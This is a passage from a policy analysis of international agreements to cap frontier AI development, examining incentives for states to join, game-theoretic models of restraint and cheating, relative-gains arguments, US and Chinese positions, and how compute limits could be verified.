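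Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, propose an institution that would give countries several reasons to join. It would be a single international laboratory with the exclusive right to develop advanced AI. Countries that would otherwise be left out would get a say in its work and a share of the results. The first results would probably be scientific, such as medical discoveries, and sharing them with another member would cost almost nothing.

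Knowledge is also hard to withhold. If the laboratory found a treatment for cancer, outsiders would soon learn of it, and few governments would want to defend keeping it from patients. The MAGIC proposal instead relies on the threat of withholding exports of AI chips and the equipment to make them, which are easier to control. Wasil and colleagues (2024), whose case studies of security agreements are cited in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, argue that joint laboratories could also attract technical talent to the institutions that oversee a treaty.

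### Market access through certification

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes using trade to induce states to join. Under its scheme, described earlier, a state can be certified only if it restricts trade in AI products with uncertified states. According to *International Agreements on AI Safety*, companies would also need a licence to train models above a compute threshold, and cloud providers could refuse to serve companies without one. The EU's AI Act similarly keeps non-compliant systems out of the European market.

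The threat to restrict trade is more credible when the restriction is a condition of the certificate. Ordinary sanctions depend on each government's willingness to hurt its own traders. Under this scheme, a state that kept trading with outsiders would risk losing its own certificate, and with it access to every other member's market. The remaining weakness is that members might not decertify a country as large as the United States.

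Trade restrictions also change how membership grows. Barrett observes that once a treaty penalises outsiders, each country prefers to join if enough others already have. Suppose certification costs a country 3 units, and losing access to each certified partner would cost it 0.5. The country stays out when there are five members, because it loses only 2.5, but joins when there are seven, because staying out would then cost 3.5. The first few members are therefore the hardest to recruit, unless one of them is very large. If the United States or China were certified, that alone might be enough to bring in countries that depend on its market.

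*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) calls for a similar coalition among democracies, with border measures against uncertified AI services that carry out tasks for customers. The paper treats limits on chip exports as temporary, because developers need less and less compute to reach a given level of capability. Access to large markets should keep its value for longer. The coalition would use that access to make profits depend on safety, so that companies would compete on safety.

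Such measures would be easier to apply to some products than others. Barrett thinks it is virtually impossible to calculate the emissions behind every traded good. AI would create a similar problem as more companies use it to design and make ordinary products. Customs officials could block an uncertified chatbot, but they would struggle to tell whether an uncertified model had written the software in a washing machine. A scheme that covered only AI services would be practical, but it would put little pressure on a country that neither exports them nor needs foreign ones.

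### Knowledge in exchange for restraint

Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, work out mathematically when a leader would pay a follower to stop competing, and use knowledge as the payment. Their inspiration is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most members gave up nuclear weapons and received help with civilian nuclear power. The model has two states, and one starts with more AI knowledge than the other. Each round goes as follows:

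1. Each state decides whether to do research, which costs it 1.
2. A state that does research may make a discovery, and it may also cause an accident that harms both states.
3. Any discovery at the frontier may turn out to be transformative AI, a breakthrough that changes the strategic balance. If so, the race ends, and from then on the winner gains and the loser suffers in every round. Nobody knows beforehand which discovery it will be.
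4. If the race has not ended, the state that is ahead can give the other as much of its extra knowledge as it likes.

If both states have a piece of knowledge, they split its benefit equally, so it is worth twice as much to the leader when only the leader has it.

Under the bargain, the follower does no research. Each time the leader makes a discovery, it gives the follower one older piece of knowledge, so the gap between them stays the same. If either side breaks the deal, both return permanently to competing. The leader benefits because it is certain to reach transformative AI first. The follower gets a growing stock of tested knowledge without paying for research, and both suffer fewer accidents.

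Whether they accept depends on the size of the gap between leader and follower. If ordinary AI advances are worth little, a wide gap is enough to prevent a race, since a distant follower gives up. If these advances are worth more, the follower will keep doing research however far behind it is, unless the leader shares. The leader may then share only if it fears that the follower will overtake it. Stafford and Trager call this a Goldilocks effect, because the gap must be neither too small nor too large. If ordinary advances are worth too much, a gap of any size will fail to prevent a race.

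In one of Stafford and Trager's numerical cases, the bargain works only when the follower is exactly two discoveries behind. A follower that is one discovery behind would rather race, and if the gap is three or more, the leader would rather keep its knowledge. Each piece of knowledge the leader shares moves 0.45 a round from the leader to the follower, while the difference between winning and losing the race is 5 a round. Higher stakes can make a deal easier to reach. When Stafford and Trager reduce the harm to the loser, so that the difference falls to 2, the bargain fails at every gap because the leader no longer fears a race enough to share.

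Paying the follower in cash would often fail where sharing knowledge works. A leader that pays cash keeps pulling ahead, so the follower's threat to start racing again weakens until the leader can stop paying. The follower, expecting this, would start racing shortly before then. The leader would expect that and stop paying even earlier, and the same reasoning repeats until the deal fails at the start. A single large payment is no better, because the follower could take the money and continue racing. Sharing knowledge keeps the follower close enough for its threat to remain real. In some cases, though, only cash works, particularly when discoveries are slow.

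The bargain can survive imperfect monitoring. In one version of the model, the follower can do research in secret, but an accident would reveal it. The deal can still hold if transformative AI is far enough away or accidents are harmful enough. In another version, the leader can hide its discoveries, so the two agree on a fixed schedule of transfers. This deal can collapse through bad luck, because when the leader has discovered nothing and has nothing to hand over, the follower cannot tell whether it is cheating.

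These results are difficult to apply to the United States and China. Nobody can say whether a lead of about seven months amounts to one discovery in the model or three, and Stafford and Trager leave open how to measure research gains in practice. The model also treats every discovery as equally likely to come next, however much a state already knows. If better AI speeds up AI research, a gap suitable for a bargain might not stay suitable for long.

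The follower also concedes a great deal by letting the other side reach transformative AI first, since it then bears the loss in every later round. The model leaves out war and sabotage, which a state in that position might consider. It also assumes that transformative AI benefits whoever gets it and that the shared danger comes from accidents during development. Someone who fears the final system itself would want neither state to build it, and Stafford and Trager accept that a complete ban might be better for the most dangerous technologies. Their result therefore supports agreements in which the leader continues and compensates others for holding back, but it gives much less support to a cap that stops both.

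### Hold-outs and reluctant payers

Critics of payment argue that it encourages governments to hold out for more. In the three-state example, the leader needs slightly more than 4 to accept the cap, but the rival and the user state would pay up to 11 between them to avoid losing it. The leader therefore has a reason to exaggerate its losses. A government that privately fears frontier AI has a reason to hide its fear, because admitting it would reduce the payment it could demand. It might even send negotiators known to dislike the treaty. *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (Barrett, 2008) recounts a real case of holding out, in which Canada and Japan demanded easier terms as a condition of ratifying the Kyoto Protocol after the United States rejected it.

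Members can reduce this problem by paying according to a rule, such as a fixed sum for each chip that a country takes out of use, because inspectors can count chips but can't measure how reluctant a government really is. Exclusion also helps because it lowers what a country can get by holding out. The treaty could discourage members from bargaining again later by requiring a deposit that a country forfeits if it leaves. In an example from Grabisch and colleagues, a cost of leaving can produce a larger stable membership.

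These remedies should work reasonably well on user states, which an agreement can usually do without. They are much weaker against the United States, because a compute cap without it would achieve little and few countries could afford to cut off trade with it. If the United States held out for large concessions, the others would have to decide whether to grant them or give up the cap.

The other objection, which Barrett raises himself, is that each payer will leave the others to pay. This is less serious if one country gains enough to pay alone, as the rival could in the example, or if the payment is access to AI models, which one or two countries could supply without contributions from others. If the payment has to be money from many countries, they can agree that no pledge is due unless the pledges reach the full amount. If the pledges only just reach that amount, each contributor knows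 that the deal fails without its share.

A contributor could still stop paying after the first payment. Members could deter this by making its own certificate or chip supply depend on continued payment, so that payers face the same penalty as everyone else. But if it stopped paying, they would have to carry out the threat against a country whose money they need.

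## The view that a shared danger is reason enough to sign

Governments would not need to pay one another to join an AI agreement if each feared what would happen without one. On this view, the main benefit of joining is avoiding a catastrophe. Scher and colleagues, whose draft agreement would cap training runs and ban research towards superintelligence, make the case most fully. They argue that nobody yet knows how to make a superintelligent system act in humanity's interests, so a system that escaped human control would threaten every country, including the one that built it. A government that believes this has no reason to want to be the first to build one.

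Scher and colleagues think a 10 per cent chance of human extinction should be reason enough to sign, since governments already impose strict rules on nuclear plants to prevent accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill far fewer people. A halt would also reduce the risks of mass unemployment, misuse of powerful AI and instability between major powers, so a government that finds talk of extinction far-fetched might still sign.

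The comparison with nuclear plants, however, leaves out competition between governments. A regulator can order every plant in the country to follow its rules, but a government considering a treaty has to weigh what it would give up by signing. If it thinks it is about to beat its rival, a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe might not persuade it to stop.

### A model of when restraint pays

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Part III*, of their study of flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (security devices in AI chips that can prove how someone is using the chips, or block forbidden uses), work out when two rival powers would keep to an AI agreement. Each power can follow the rules or secretly break them to get ahead. If one discovers that the other is cheating, it abandons the agreement too, and they race without limits. The model uses four quantities:

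- **U(C)** is the value, or utility, of the agreement to a state when both sides keep it. Aarne and Petrie set this at 1 and measure everything else against it.
- **U(W)** is the value of winning the race without a catastrophe. If U(W) is 1.5, a state values winning one and a half times as much as the agreement.
- **P(doom)** is the probability that an unrestricted race ends in catastrophe for both sides, such as losing control of AI, a destructive war or a disastrous misuse.
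- **P(W|D)** is the probability that a state wins the race, given that it was the first to defect, which means breaking the agreement.

Defeat and catastrophe both count as 0. A state that breaks the agreement therefore gets something only if the race avoids catastrophe and it wins. Keeping the agreement is the better choice when

*U(W) × (1 − P(doom)) × P(W|D) < 1*

In Aarne and Petrie's main example, U(W) is 1.5 and P(doom) is 0.1. Multiplying 1.5 by 0.9 gives 1.35, so cheating is worthwhile only if the cheat's chance of winning is above 1 ÷ 1.35, or about 0.74. They think a cheat would be very unlikely to have such a high chance under a good verification system. If the rival discovers the cheating quickly and responds, the cheat's chance of winning stays close to 0.5.

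The value of 1.5 for U(W) is a compromise. States that valued territory and resources in proportion to their quantity might put it from 2 to 10, while states that mostly wanted to keep what they had would put it near 1. For P(doom), Aarne and Petrie start from a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine-learning researchers, in which the median respondent saw at least a 5 per cent chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. They use a higher figure because the respondents were allowing for possible cooperation between governments, and probably weren't counting lesser catastrophes such as a war between great powers.

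The result is sensitive to both numbers. If winning is worth 2, the threshold falls from 0.74 to 0.56, and a cheat needs only slightly better than even odds. Raising P(doom) to one third would bring the threshold back to about 0.75. Beyond a certain level of danger, the odds stop mattering. Even a state that was sure to win would keep the agreement if P(doom) were above 1 − 1/U(W), which is one in three when U(W) is 1.5. (Aarne and Petrie print this condition as 1/U(W), which looks like a slip because it doesn't follow from their formula.)

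The result also depends on the type of agreement. If inspectors only check how members use their chips, a state that cheats gains little before its rival reacts, but both sides still have plenty of unrestricted chips, and the race that follows could be very fast. If the chips themselves block forbidden uses, cheating is harder, but a state that found a way around the block could get far ahead while its rival's chips were still restricted. Aarne and Petrie think this risk could make governments less willing to sign an agreement that relies on such chips.

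### What would bring the leader in

Aarne and Petrie treat joining as another round of the same game, except that one side starts ahead. They suggest that even a state with an 80 per cent chance of winning might join. The following calculations, which use their formula but are not in their paper, show that its decision depends heavily on how great the danger is.

If U(W) is 1.5 and P(doom) is 0.1, a leader with an 80 per cent chance of winning expects 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 1.08 outside the agreement. Equal terms would give each side 1, so the leader refuses. The follower, with a 20 per cent chance, expects only 0.27 outside, so it would gain 0.73 by signing on equal terms. It could concede slightly more than 0.08 to bring the leader in and still be much better off.

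If P(doom) is 20 per cent instead, the leader expects a payoff of 0.96 outside the agreement and joins without any concession. It prefers joining once P(doom) exceeds about 17 per cent. A modest rise in the leader's estimate of the danger can therefore replace a side payment. A follower could try to raise that estimate by sharing evidence of dangerous behaviour in its own AI systems, although the leader would know that the follower gains from frightening it.

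Greater fear of catastrophe can also lead both sides to sign when no payment between them would. Suppose each side believes it has an 80 per cent chance of winning, perhaps because one relies on having more chips and the other on having better methods. At a P(doom) of 0.1, each expects 1.08 outside the agreement. Together they would need at least 2.16 to sign, but the agreement is worth only 2 in total, so no payment between them can satisfy both. At a P(doom) of 0.2, each expects only 0.96 outside, so both sign.

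### Defeat, disagreement and leftover danger

In the model, defeat and catastrophe are both worth 0, so a government is indifferent between human extinction and its rival winning. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that this is unrealistic. The table below shows what happens if defeat is worth 0.3, with the leader's chance of winning still at 80 per cent and U(W) still at 1.5. A state joins on equal terms if its figure is below 1.

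| P(doom) | Leader outside, defeat worth 0 | Follower outside, defeat worth 0 | Leader outside, defeat worth 0.3 | Follower outside, defeat worth 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1.14 | 0.29 | 1.20 | 0.51 |
| 0.1 | 1.08 | 0.27 | 1.13 | 0.49 |
| 0.2 | 0.96 | 0.24 | 1.01 | 0.43 |
| 0.3 | 0.84 | 0.21 | 0.88 | 0.38 |

If losing the race is less bad, racing is less risky. At a P(doom) of 0.2, the leader now expects a payoff of 1.01 outside the agreement, so it narrowly refuses to join. It joins without payment only if P(doom) is above about 0.21. An existing agreement is also less stable, because a member would now be tempted to cheat at a 0.68 chance of winning, down from 0.74. The follower still does much better inside the agreement, but it has less to lose from a race and would pay less to avoid one.

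The model also assumes that both sides agree on the risk, and it can't show whose estimate is right if they don't. Suppose defeat is worth 0 again, the leader thinks P(doom) is 0.05 and the follower thinks it is 0.2. The leader expects 1.14 without an agreement, so it wants a concession worth at least 0.14. The follower expects only 0.24, so it would make that concession. A deal is still possible, but the more frightened government has to offer more because the other is less worried.

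Aarne and Petrie also assume that the agreement removes the danger completely. If it left a 5 per cent chance of catastrophe, membership would be worth 0.95 instead of 1, and the leader that expected 0.96 outside would no longer join. Some danger would probably remain under a cap. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of AI capability falls by two-thirds every year. After five years at that rate, a training run at the ceiling would achieve what takes 243 times as much compute today. They therefore want to restrict research as well, though they expect the restriction to be unpopular.

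### Free riders and the chip embargo

Governments that fear the danger can still free-ride on others' restraint. For example, the danger gives Brazil a reason to want the United States and China to keep to a cap, but no reason to accept inspections itself.

This objection is much weaker for the two leading countries, because neither could free ride on the other for long. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If only the United States and China stopped, someone else would probably catch up within a couple of years.

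To persuade everyone else to join, Scher and colleagues rely mainly on access to chips. Under their draft, members could normally buy AI chips from one another but would normally refuse to sell them to non-members. Members would also need authorisation to sell non-members other advanced chips, including phone processors. A country that stayed out could still rent monitored chips in a member's data centre, although Scher and colleagues say that members could stop this too. If a non-member tried to build superintelligence, members could respond with sanctions and, as a last resort, sabotage or military strikes.

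Joining would be fairly cheap because the members of the agreement's Executive Council, at first only the United States and China, pay the regular budget. But other members would have to accept that the Council can amend the agreement without their consent. For a country that only uses AI, that might be a bigger drawback than the inspections. The wider ban on advanced chips would probably be such a country's best reason to join.

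This reply to the free-riding objection is a form of exclusion, so for most countries the shared-danger view depends on the material incentives that the first view recommends. However, the danger makes the threat of exclusion more believable. In an ordinary trade dispute, a government may give in to exporters who want to resume sales, but it has a much stronger reason to keep refusing if it thinks an unmonitored data centre could kill its own citizens. The embargo would still need both leading countries to join, because China could supply outsiders with its own chips if it stayed out.

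### Terms for leaving and for loosening the limits

A government's decision to join also depends on how hard it would be to leave. After joining, the government may learn that AI is less dangerous than it feared, or see a country outside the agreement catching up. Finke, in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, distinguishes two ways to handle this. A relaxation condition raises the compute limit for everyone once members have met some test of safety. A withdrawal clause lets one member leave on its own.

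In the earlier example, such terms could decide whether the leader signs. Suppose the leader puts P(doom) at 0.1, but expects research during the agreement to show that it is either 0 or 0.2, with equal probability. If the leader can never leave, membership is worth 1, so it prefers to race for 1.08. If it can leave freely and keeps its lead, it will race for 1.2 if P(doom) turns out to be 0 and stay for 1 if it turns out to be 0.2. Joining is then worth 1.1 on average, so it signs. The follower gets an average of 0.65, which is worse than under a permanent agreement but much better than the 0.27 it expects from racing now.

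The two proposals give very different terms:

| | Scher and colleagues | Finke |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | Unlimited | Five years, with a possible two-year extension |
| Who can loosen the limit | The Executive Council, by consensus | The members, on conditions that a new organisation proposes |
| If they cannot agree | The limit stays | The agreement ends, unless members extend it |
| Notice before leaving | 12 months | 4 months |
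| What a departing member gives up | Its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment | Nothing specified |

Scher and colleagues suggest loosening the limits only after researchers have had years of success in solving AI safety problems and have agreed on methods that would work for superintelligence. They also want strong controls on misuse and a single, globally monitored project to develop AI. Under their draft, China could keep the cap in place by voting against any change. This might worry an American government that expected the danger to pass, especially since leaving would mean giving up the chips that gave it the lead.

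Finke's terms should be easier for that government to accept. But Finke acknowledges that companies could spend the five years preparing to race the day the agreement expires. A follower would also have reason to worry that the leader would declare the danger over as soon as doing so was convenient.

The four-month notice period comes from how quickly a country can build a data centre. Finke imagines a country outside the agreement that obtains enough chips for a training run at the limit and starts building. The fastest completed frontier data centre took about four months, so a member that gave notice at the start of construction would be free to respond by the time the outsider was ready. (Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause if no outsider could realistically catch up.)

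Four months' notice is short for a treaty. Finke compares it with the 86 international agreements studied by Koremenos and Nau (2010) in *Exit, No Exit*, where about 72 per cent of notice periods are longer. Koremenos and Nau find that long notice periods are more common where members have a strong incentive to break the rules. A compute cap creates such an incentive, so their finding suggests a period closer to the 12 months in the Scher draft. Finke, however, is more worried about a new competitor outside the agreement than about a member that leaves to get ahead of the others.

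It is unclear whether requiring longer notice for withdrawal would attract or deter members. *How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement signature preferences* (Peacock, Morin and Tremblay-Auger, 2020) examined 619 environmental treaties. Between 2004 and 2014, a state's odds of signing were about ten times higher if a treaty required more than 12 months' notice than if it required exactly 12. But only around 2 per cent of the treaties required such long notice, and in the previous decade it was associated with lower odds of signing.

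Peacock and colleagues also report two results that may be more useful for AI. States were much less likely to sign treaties that threatened violators with penalties such as sanctions, and more likely to sign treaties that let members adjust or opt out of some commitments without leaving. These are only correlations, and strict treaties may deal with harder problems. Still, the results suggest that a cap with a workable way to loosen it would attract more members than one that members could only leave.

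### How seriously officials take the danger

In the example with an 80 per cent chance of winning, the leader must put P(doom) at about 17 per cent before it will join without payment, or 21 per cent if defeat is worth 0.3. The median researcher's estimate of 5 per cent is below both thresholds. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong at 10 to 25 per cent, a range that includes both. Scher and colleagues also cite a 2023 survey in which 38 per cent of respondents from leading AI conferences saw at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome, assuming that AI eventually outperforms people at everything.

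There is less evidence about the officials who would make the decision. Scher and colleagues judged that, as of mid-2025, neither the United States nor China was worried enough about superintelligence to agree to a halt. Their judgement is more credible because they have good reason to want the opposite to be true, but it is more than a year old, and AI has become far more capable since. They expect leaders to act once they understand the danger, but two governments could read the same evidence differently.

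In 2024 the two governments agreed to restrict AI's control over nuclear weapons, a narrower shared danger, but this did not require either side to give up a lead in frontier AI. In 2023 António Guterres, then the UN Secretary-General, supported creating an AI organisation similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency, but support for a new agency is weak evidence of whether UN member governments would accept a cap.

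Finke assumes that the governments signing an agreement would fear AI about as much as governments feared nuclear war in the 1960s. President Kennedy reportedly put the chance of the Cuban missile crisis leading to nuclear war at one in three or higher. In Aarne and Petrie's model, with U(W) at 1.5 and defeat worth 0, a one-in-three risk is roughly the point at which even a state certain to win would prefer an agreement.

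Finke defends the assumption by citing a 2023 statement in which leading AI figures from both countries compared the risk of extinction from AI to that of nuclear war. The statement is evidence of what scientists and executives think, but their governments may disagree. Finke also argues that any state willing to negotiate a limit would probably share this fear. That is reasonable when designing a treaty for governments that have already decided to negotiate, but it can't show that governments will make that decision.

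Officials could also start with steps they would take even if they were less afraid. Scher and colleagues describe a sequence that begins with a joint declaration and early work on verification. The United States and China would then exchange confidential information about their most consequential systems and warn each other before large training runs, and would accept a cap only later. A government gives up much less by taking the early steps than by surrendering a lead, so even one that put P(doom) at 5 per cent might take them, and what it learned could change its estimate. But a cap may protect governments less if they wait until they are frightened enough to sign. Scher and colleagues warn that waiting makes a cap harder to enforce, because chips spread to more places and governments have more time to build secret data centres.

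## The view that rivals will not give up an advantage

The calculations so far assume that a government signs when it expects to be better off inside an agreement than outside. Sceptics think this leaves out the most important consideration for the United States and China, which is how much the other country gains. If AI will decide which country is stronger, either government may refuse a deal that would benefit both.

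### Counting a rival's gain as a loss

The argument is older than AI. Grieco (1988), in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation*, starts from the fact that no authority protects states from one another. A state therefore has to worry that today's partner will grow stronger from a deal and become tomorrow's threat. Lieshout (1992), in *Neo-institutional realism*, sets out and criticises the formula that Grieco uses for this:

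*value of a deal = own gain − k × (rival's gain − own gain)*

Here *k* measures how much the state minds a gap between the two gains. Suppose a deal is worth 3 to the United States and 5 to China. If *k* is 0.7, the United States values the deal at 3 − 0.7 × 2 = 1.6 and still signs. It refuses only if *k* is above 1.5.

A simpler rule is to subtract a share of everything the rival gains. A state that subtracts 0.7 of it values the same deal at 3 − 0.7 × 5 = −0.5, so it refuses. (This gives the same decisions as Grieco's formula with *k* at about 2.3.)

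Even that state would accept a more even split. If China gave the United States 0.5, the United States would value the deal at 3.5 − 0.7 × 4.5 = 0.35, and China would still be well ahead. It is impossible to find a split that makes both sides better off only if each subtracts the whole of the other's gain from its own.

The sceptics' case is strongest if AI pushes governments close to that extreme. Two countries can divide money or chips, but they can't both be ahead. If AI speeds up AI research, a small lead today could also become a large one later, so a government might refuse to give up any of its lead.

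Lieshout mainly objects that Grieco neglects what happens without a deal. A driver heading straight for another car will swerve, even if the other driver ends up looking braver, because the alternative is a crash. A government that subtracted all of its rival's gain from its own would put no value on a treaty that saved both countries from destruction. No sane government thinks like that, so fear of a shared catastrophe should make relative gains matter less.

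In *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, Snidal (1991) finds that relative gains impede cooperation between two states, but much less among a larger number. Suppose the United States had a second, equally important rival that stayed out of the deal and gained nothing. If the United States compared itself with the two rivals' average gain of 2.5, it would subtract 0.7 of that average and value the deal at 1.25. Snidal allows that relative gains may still matter where a few states dominate. His finding therefore gives more reason to expect cooperation on a certification scheme with fifty members than on a compute cap that depends on two.

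Powell (1991), in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*, links a state's concern about relative gains to the constraints it faces, above all whether a rival could use its gain in a war. According to *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2024), Powell's later work treats the strength of this concern as something to explain, for instance by whether attackers or defenders have the advantage. The United States can tolerate better crop forecasts in China more easily than better cyberweapons, but the same frontier model may produce both.

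### What Washington and Beijing have said

The Trump administration has made the relative-gains argument openly. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 argues that the country with the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and benefit economically and militarily, and it treats American dominance as a national security imperative. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, Vice-President JD Vance argued that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off, and that no one would win the AI future by worrying about safety. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the UN Security Council in September 2025 that the United States rejected centralised international control of AI.

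Only some of these reasons concern China. An administration that thinks regulation stifles useful technology would dislike a cap even if it had no rival, and better inspections would not change its mind.

Chinese officials have mostly complained about being held back. In July 2025, Premier Li Qiang warned a conference in Shanghai that AI could become an exclusive game for a few countries and companies, and listed chip shortages among the obstacles. China's Global AI Governance Initiative, published by its foreign ministry in 2023, opposes exclusive groups and the use of technological monopolies to disrupt supply chains. Beijing therefore has reason to distrust a limit on compute if the United States proposes it, since the United States already restricts China's access to chips. A cap might still suit China, which has far fewer chips than the United States, but Beijing would have to believe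 that the cap would actually bind American companies.

China may not be racing in the way Washington fears. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that the United States and China both have a vital interest in averting a race to superintelligence, and that China does not obviously talk or act in public as if it wants to get there first. But public behaviour is weak evidence about a secret programme, and an American president would want stronger evidence before slowing down. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes how the idea of a race sustains itself, with every major player professing support for responsible AI but putting off concrete limits while it strives for the lead.

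The Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) reports that by September 2026 fear of catastrophe had put AI at the top of the agenda for Trump and Xi's next meeting. But *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (Forlini, 2026) describes both men as seemingly uninterested in a slowdown, even though the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI were asking for one. *AI Safety* (Lewis, Rostoum and colleagues, 2026) also expects little agreement.

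### Why inspections can prevent a deal

Suppose both governments did want a limit. They would still have to check on each other, and Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that checking is the main reason why most arms control fails. In their model, one state promises not to arm and the other rewards it with concessions. There are three possible outcomes:

- If satellites and spies can detect cheating well enough, the two can make a deal without inspections.
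- If they cannot, the first state has to admit inspectors. Greater access makes cheating easier to detect, but it also teaches the other side how to attack. A deal is possible if some level of access is enough to reveal cheating without making an attack tempting.
- If no level of access meets both conditions, there is no deal.

If states had nothing to fear from inspectors, a deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat, because each state could let inspectors go anywhere.

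Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. The office that had concealed the weapons also protected Saddam Hussein, and the CIA had placed agents in earlier inspection teams. The US government took the obstruction as a sign of guilt, which Coe and Vaynman think contributed to the 2003 war.

Between the world wars, the great powers agreed to limit battleships, which took years to build in open shipyards, but not armies or aircraft. Checking limits on armies or aircraft would have required inspectors, and Britain did not want France to discover how low British military supplies were. The arms races that Coe and Vaynman study account for almost 40 per cent of all global arming in the past two centuries.

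The best evidence against the sceptics is that the United States and the Soviet Union did reach agreements. But both had feared nuclear war for years before they limited their missiles. Although fear may have led them to negotiate, they also needed a safe way to check compliance. Talks on a freeze failed in 1964, and Coe and Vaynman argue that the similar SALT I talks later succeeded because satellites had improved. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles needed inspections because the missiles were mobile. The United States first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realised that it couldn't accept them itself. The final treaty relied on narrower inspections, with a sensor that could identify a banned missile without revealing the details of permitted ones.

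### Whether data centres are easier to inspect

In some ways, data centres should be easier to inspect than weapons sites. Private companies own most of them, and Coe and Vaynman expect inspections to be safer at civilian sites that hold few military secrets. Governments could keep military secrets out of these sites by running military AI in separate buildings. Inspections would probably still be riskier for China, because it conceals more that inspectors could discover.

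The same chips can run a chatbot or design a weapon, so inspectors need to know what the chips are doing as well as where they are. Interwar governments faced the same problem with aircraft factories. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) describes the dilemma for arms control as how to limit a costly military competition without giving up valuable civilian uses.

Careless inspections would be a greater risk to the leading state under an AI agreement than under a missile agreement, even if its data centres contain nothing military. An inspector at a missile factory might learn how to defeat the missile, but one who copied a model's parameters or training methods would be taking the technology that gives the state its lead.

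Inspectors could limit what they see. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests that they examine only randomly chosen chips or racks, to find out whether anyone has tampered with remote monitoring equipment. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) adds cameras, which data centres already use, and checks on building designs, so that a declared data centre cannot contain a hidden room full of chips.

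Another solution is a trusted outsider that reports only whether each country is complying. The draft by Scher and colleagues only partly uses this approach, because its monitoring body is not allowed to filter or withhold compliance information, including inspection results, from the United States. That should reassure Washington, but it protects China less than a body that reported only violations would.

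The lower a ceiling is, the more inspection it needs. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, report that satellites reliably find data centres above about 10 megawatts, roughly 10,000 H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones. At the speed assumed earlier for an H100, a 10-megawatt site would reach the proposed ceiling of 10^24 FLOP in about three days, and a 1-megawatt site, which satellites might miss, would reach it in about a month. A 10-megawatt site would take almost eight years to reach a ceiling of 10^27 FLOP. Satellites might therefore be enough to enforce a high ceiling, but a low one would require the kind of access that governments fear.

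Koopmanschap and Barten think that new chips are fairly easy to track because so few companies can make them. Existing chips are the bigger problem. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. It attributes about 1.1 million of the other 4.5 million to China, and the rest belong to smaller companies and unknown owners. Epoch AI has identified the sites of only 15 per cent of the chips, although it was looking only for large sites.

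### How long a leader can afford to wait

If the United States paused and China cheated, the United States would need to find out and restart before China overtook it. The economist Li Gan models this problem in *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026). In the model, two countries agree to stop making their AI more capable but continue safety research. The follower starts six months behind and gets about 81 per cent of its initial progress by learning from the leader. Once the leader stops, a follower that cheats has less and less to copy, so it takes 12 months to catch up.

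A lead measured in months can therefore understate how long the leader has. For a follower whose own research proceeds at a constant speed, Gan gives the formula

*catch-up time ÷ lead = (1 + u) × ln(1 + u) ÷ u*

where *u* is the follower's progress from copying divided by its progress from its own research. Applying this to the estimate of about seven months for the American lead gives a wide range. If China gets four-fifths of its progress from copying, it needs about 14 months to catch a paused United States. If it gets half, it needs just under 10, and if it gets none, it needs only the seven.

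The lead is also uncertain. Gan assumes six months, based on a range of four to eight months in a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Comparing public models may also mismeasure the lead if companies in either country have stronger models they have not released.

Gan then asks whether monitoring would be worth its cost. In his main example, a pause that both sides keep is worth 2.5 to each, an open race is worth 1 to each, and cheating without being caught in time is worth 3.2 to the cheat. Monitoring is therefore worth up to 1.5 to each side. A 32 per cent chance of being caught would deter cheating, because a cheat risks losing 1.5 to gain 0.7. That may not satisfy a defence ministry, since anyone who did cheat would still succeed about two times in three.

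Both countries keep adding chips during the pause, so a country that cheated could catch up faster. Monitoring then has to be faster too, which costs more. The table shows the cost under Gan's assumptions.

| Months into the pause | Follower's catch-up time | Cost of enough monitoring | Most each side would pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 0.86 | 1.5 |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 1.20 | 1.5 |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 1.80 | 1.5 |

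The agreement stops being worthwhile after about 19 months. It could last almost 32 months if monitoring cost half as much, but the two countries would never start it if monitoring cost twice as much. A follower with as many chips as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months, which would also rule out an agreement at these costs. China's shortage of chips, which makes American sceptics confident of winning, would therefore also make a pause safer for the United States.

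A pause is harder to sustain when the race is very unequal. Gan's example assumes each side would get half of the strategic control at stake. If the follower expected only 35 per cent, Gan's formulas put the cost of enough monitoring at 1.49 when the pause begins, but the follower would pay no more than 1.32. It would gain less from a pause that kept it in second place, and more from cheating successfully. The leader might have to offer it something extra to make the pause last.

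These values are invented, and Gan counts only the resources that monitoring uses, leaving out the harm if inspectors reveal secrets. He also assumes that overtaking a paused leader is valuable in itself. In his example, a leader that waited out a full 36-month pause while the follower cheated would still reach the final level of AI first. If all that matters is who reaches that level first, the follower has little reason to cheat.

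### Which facts would settle the disagreement

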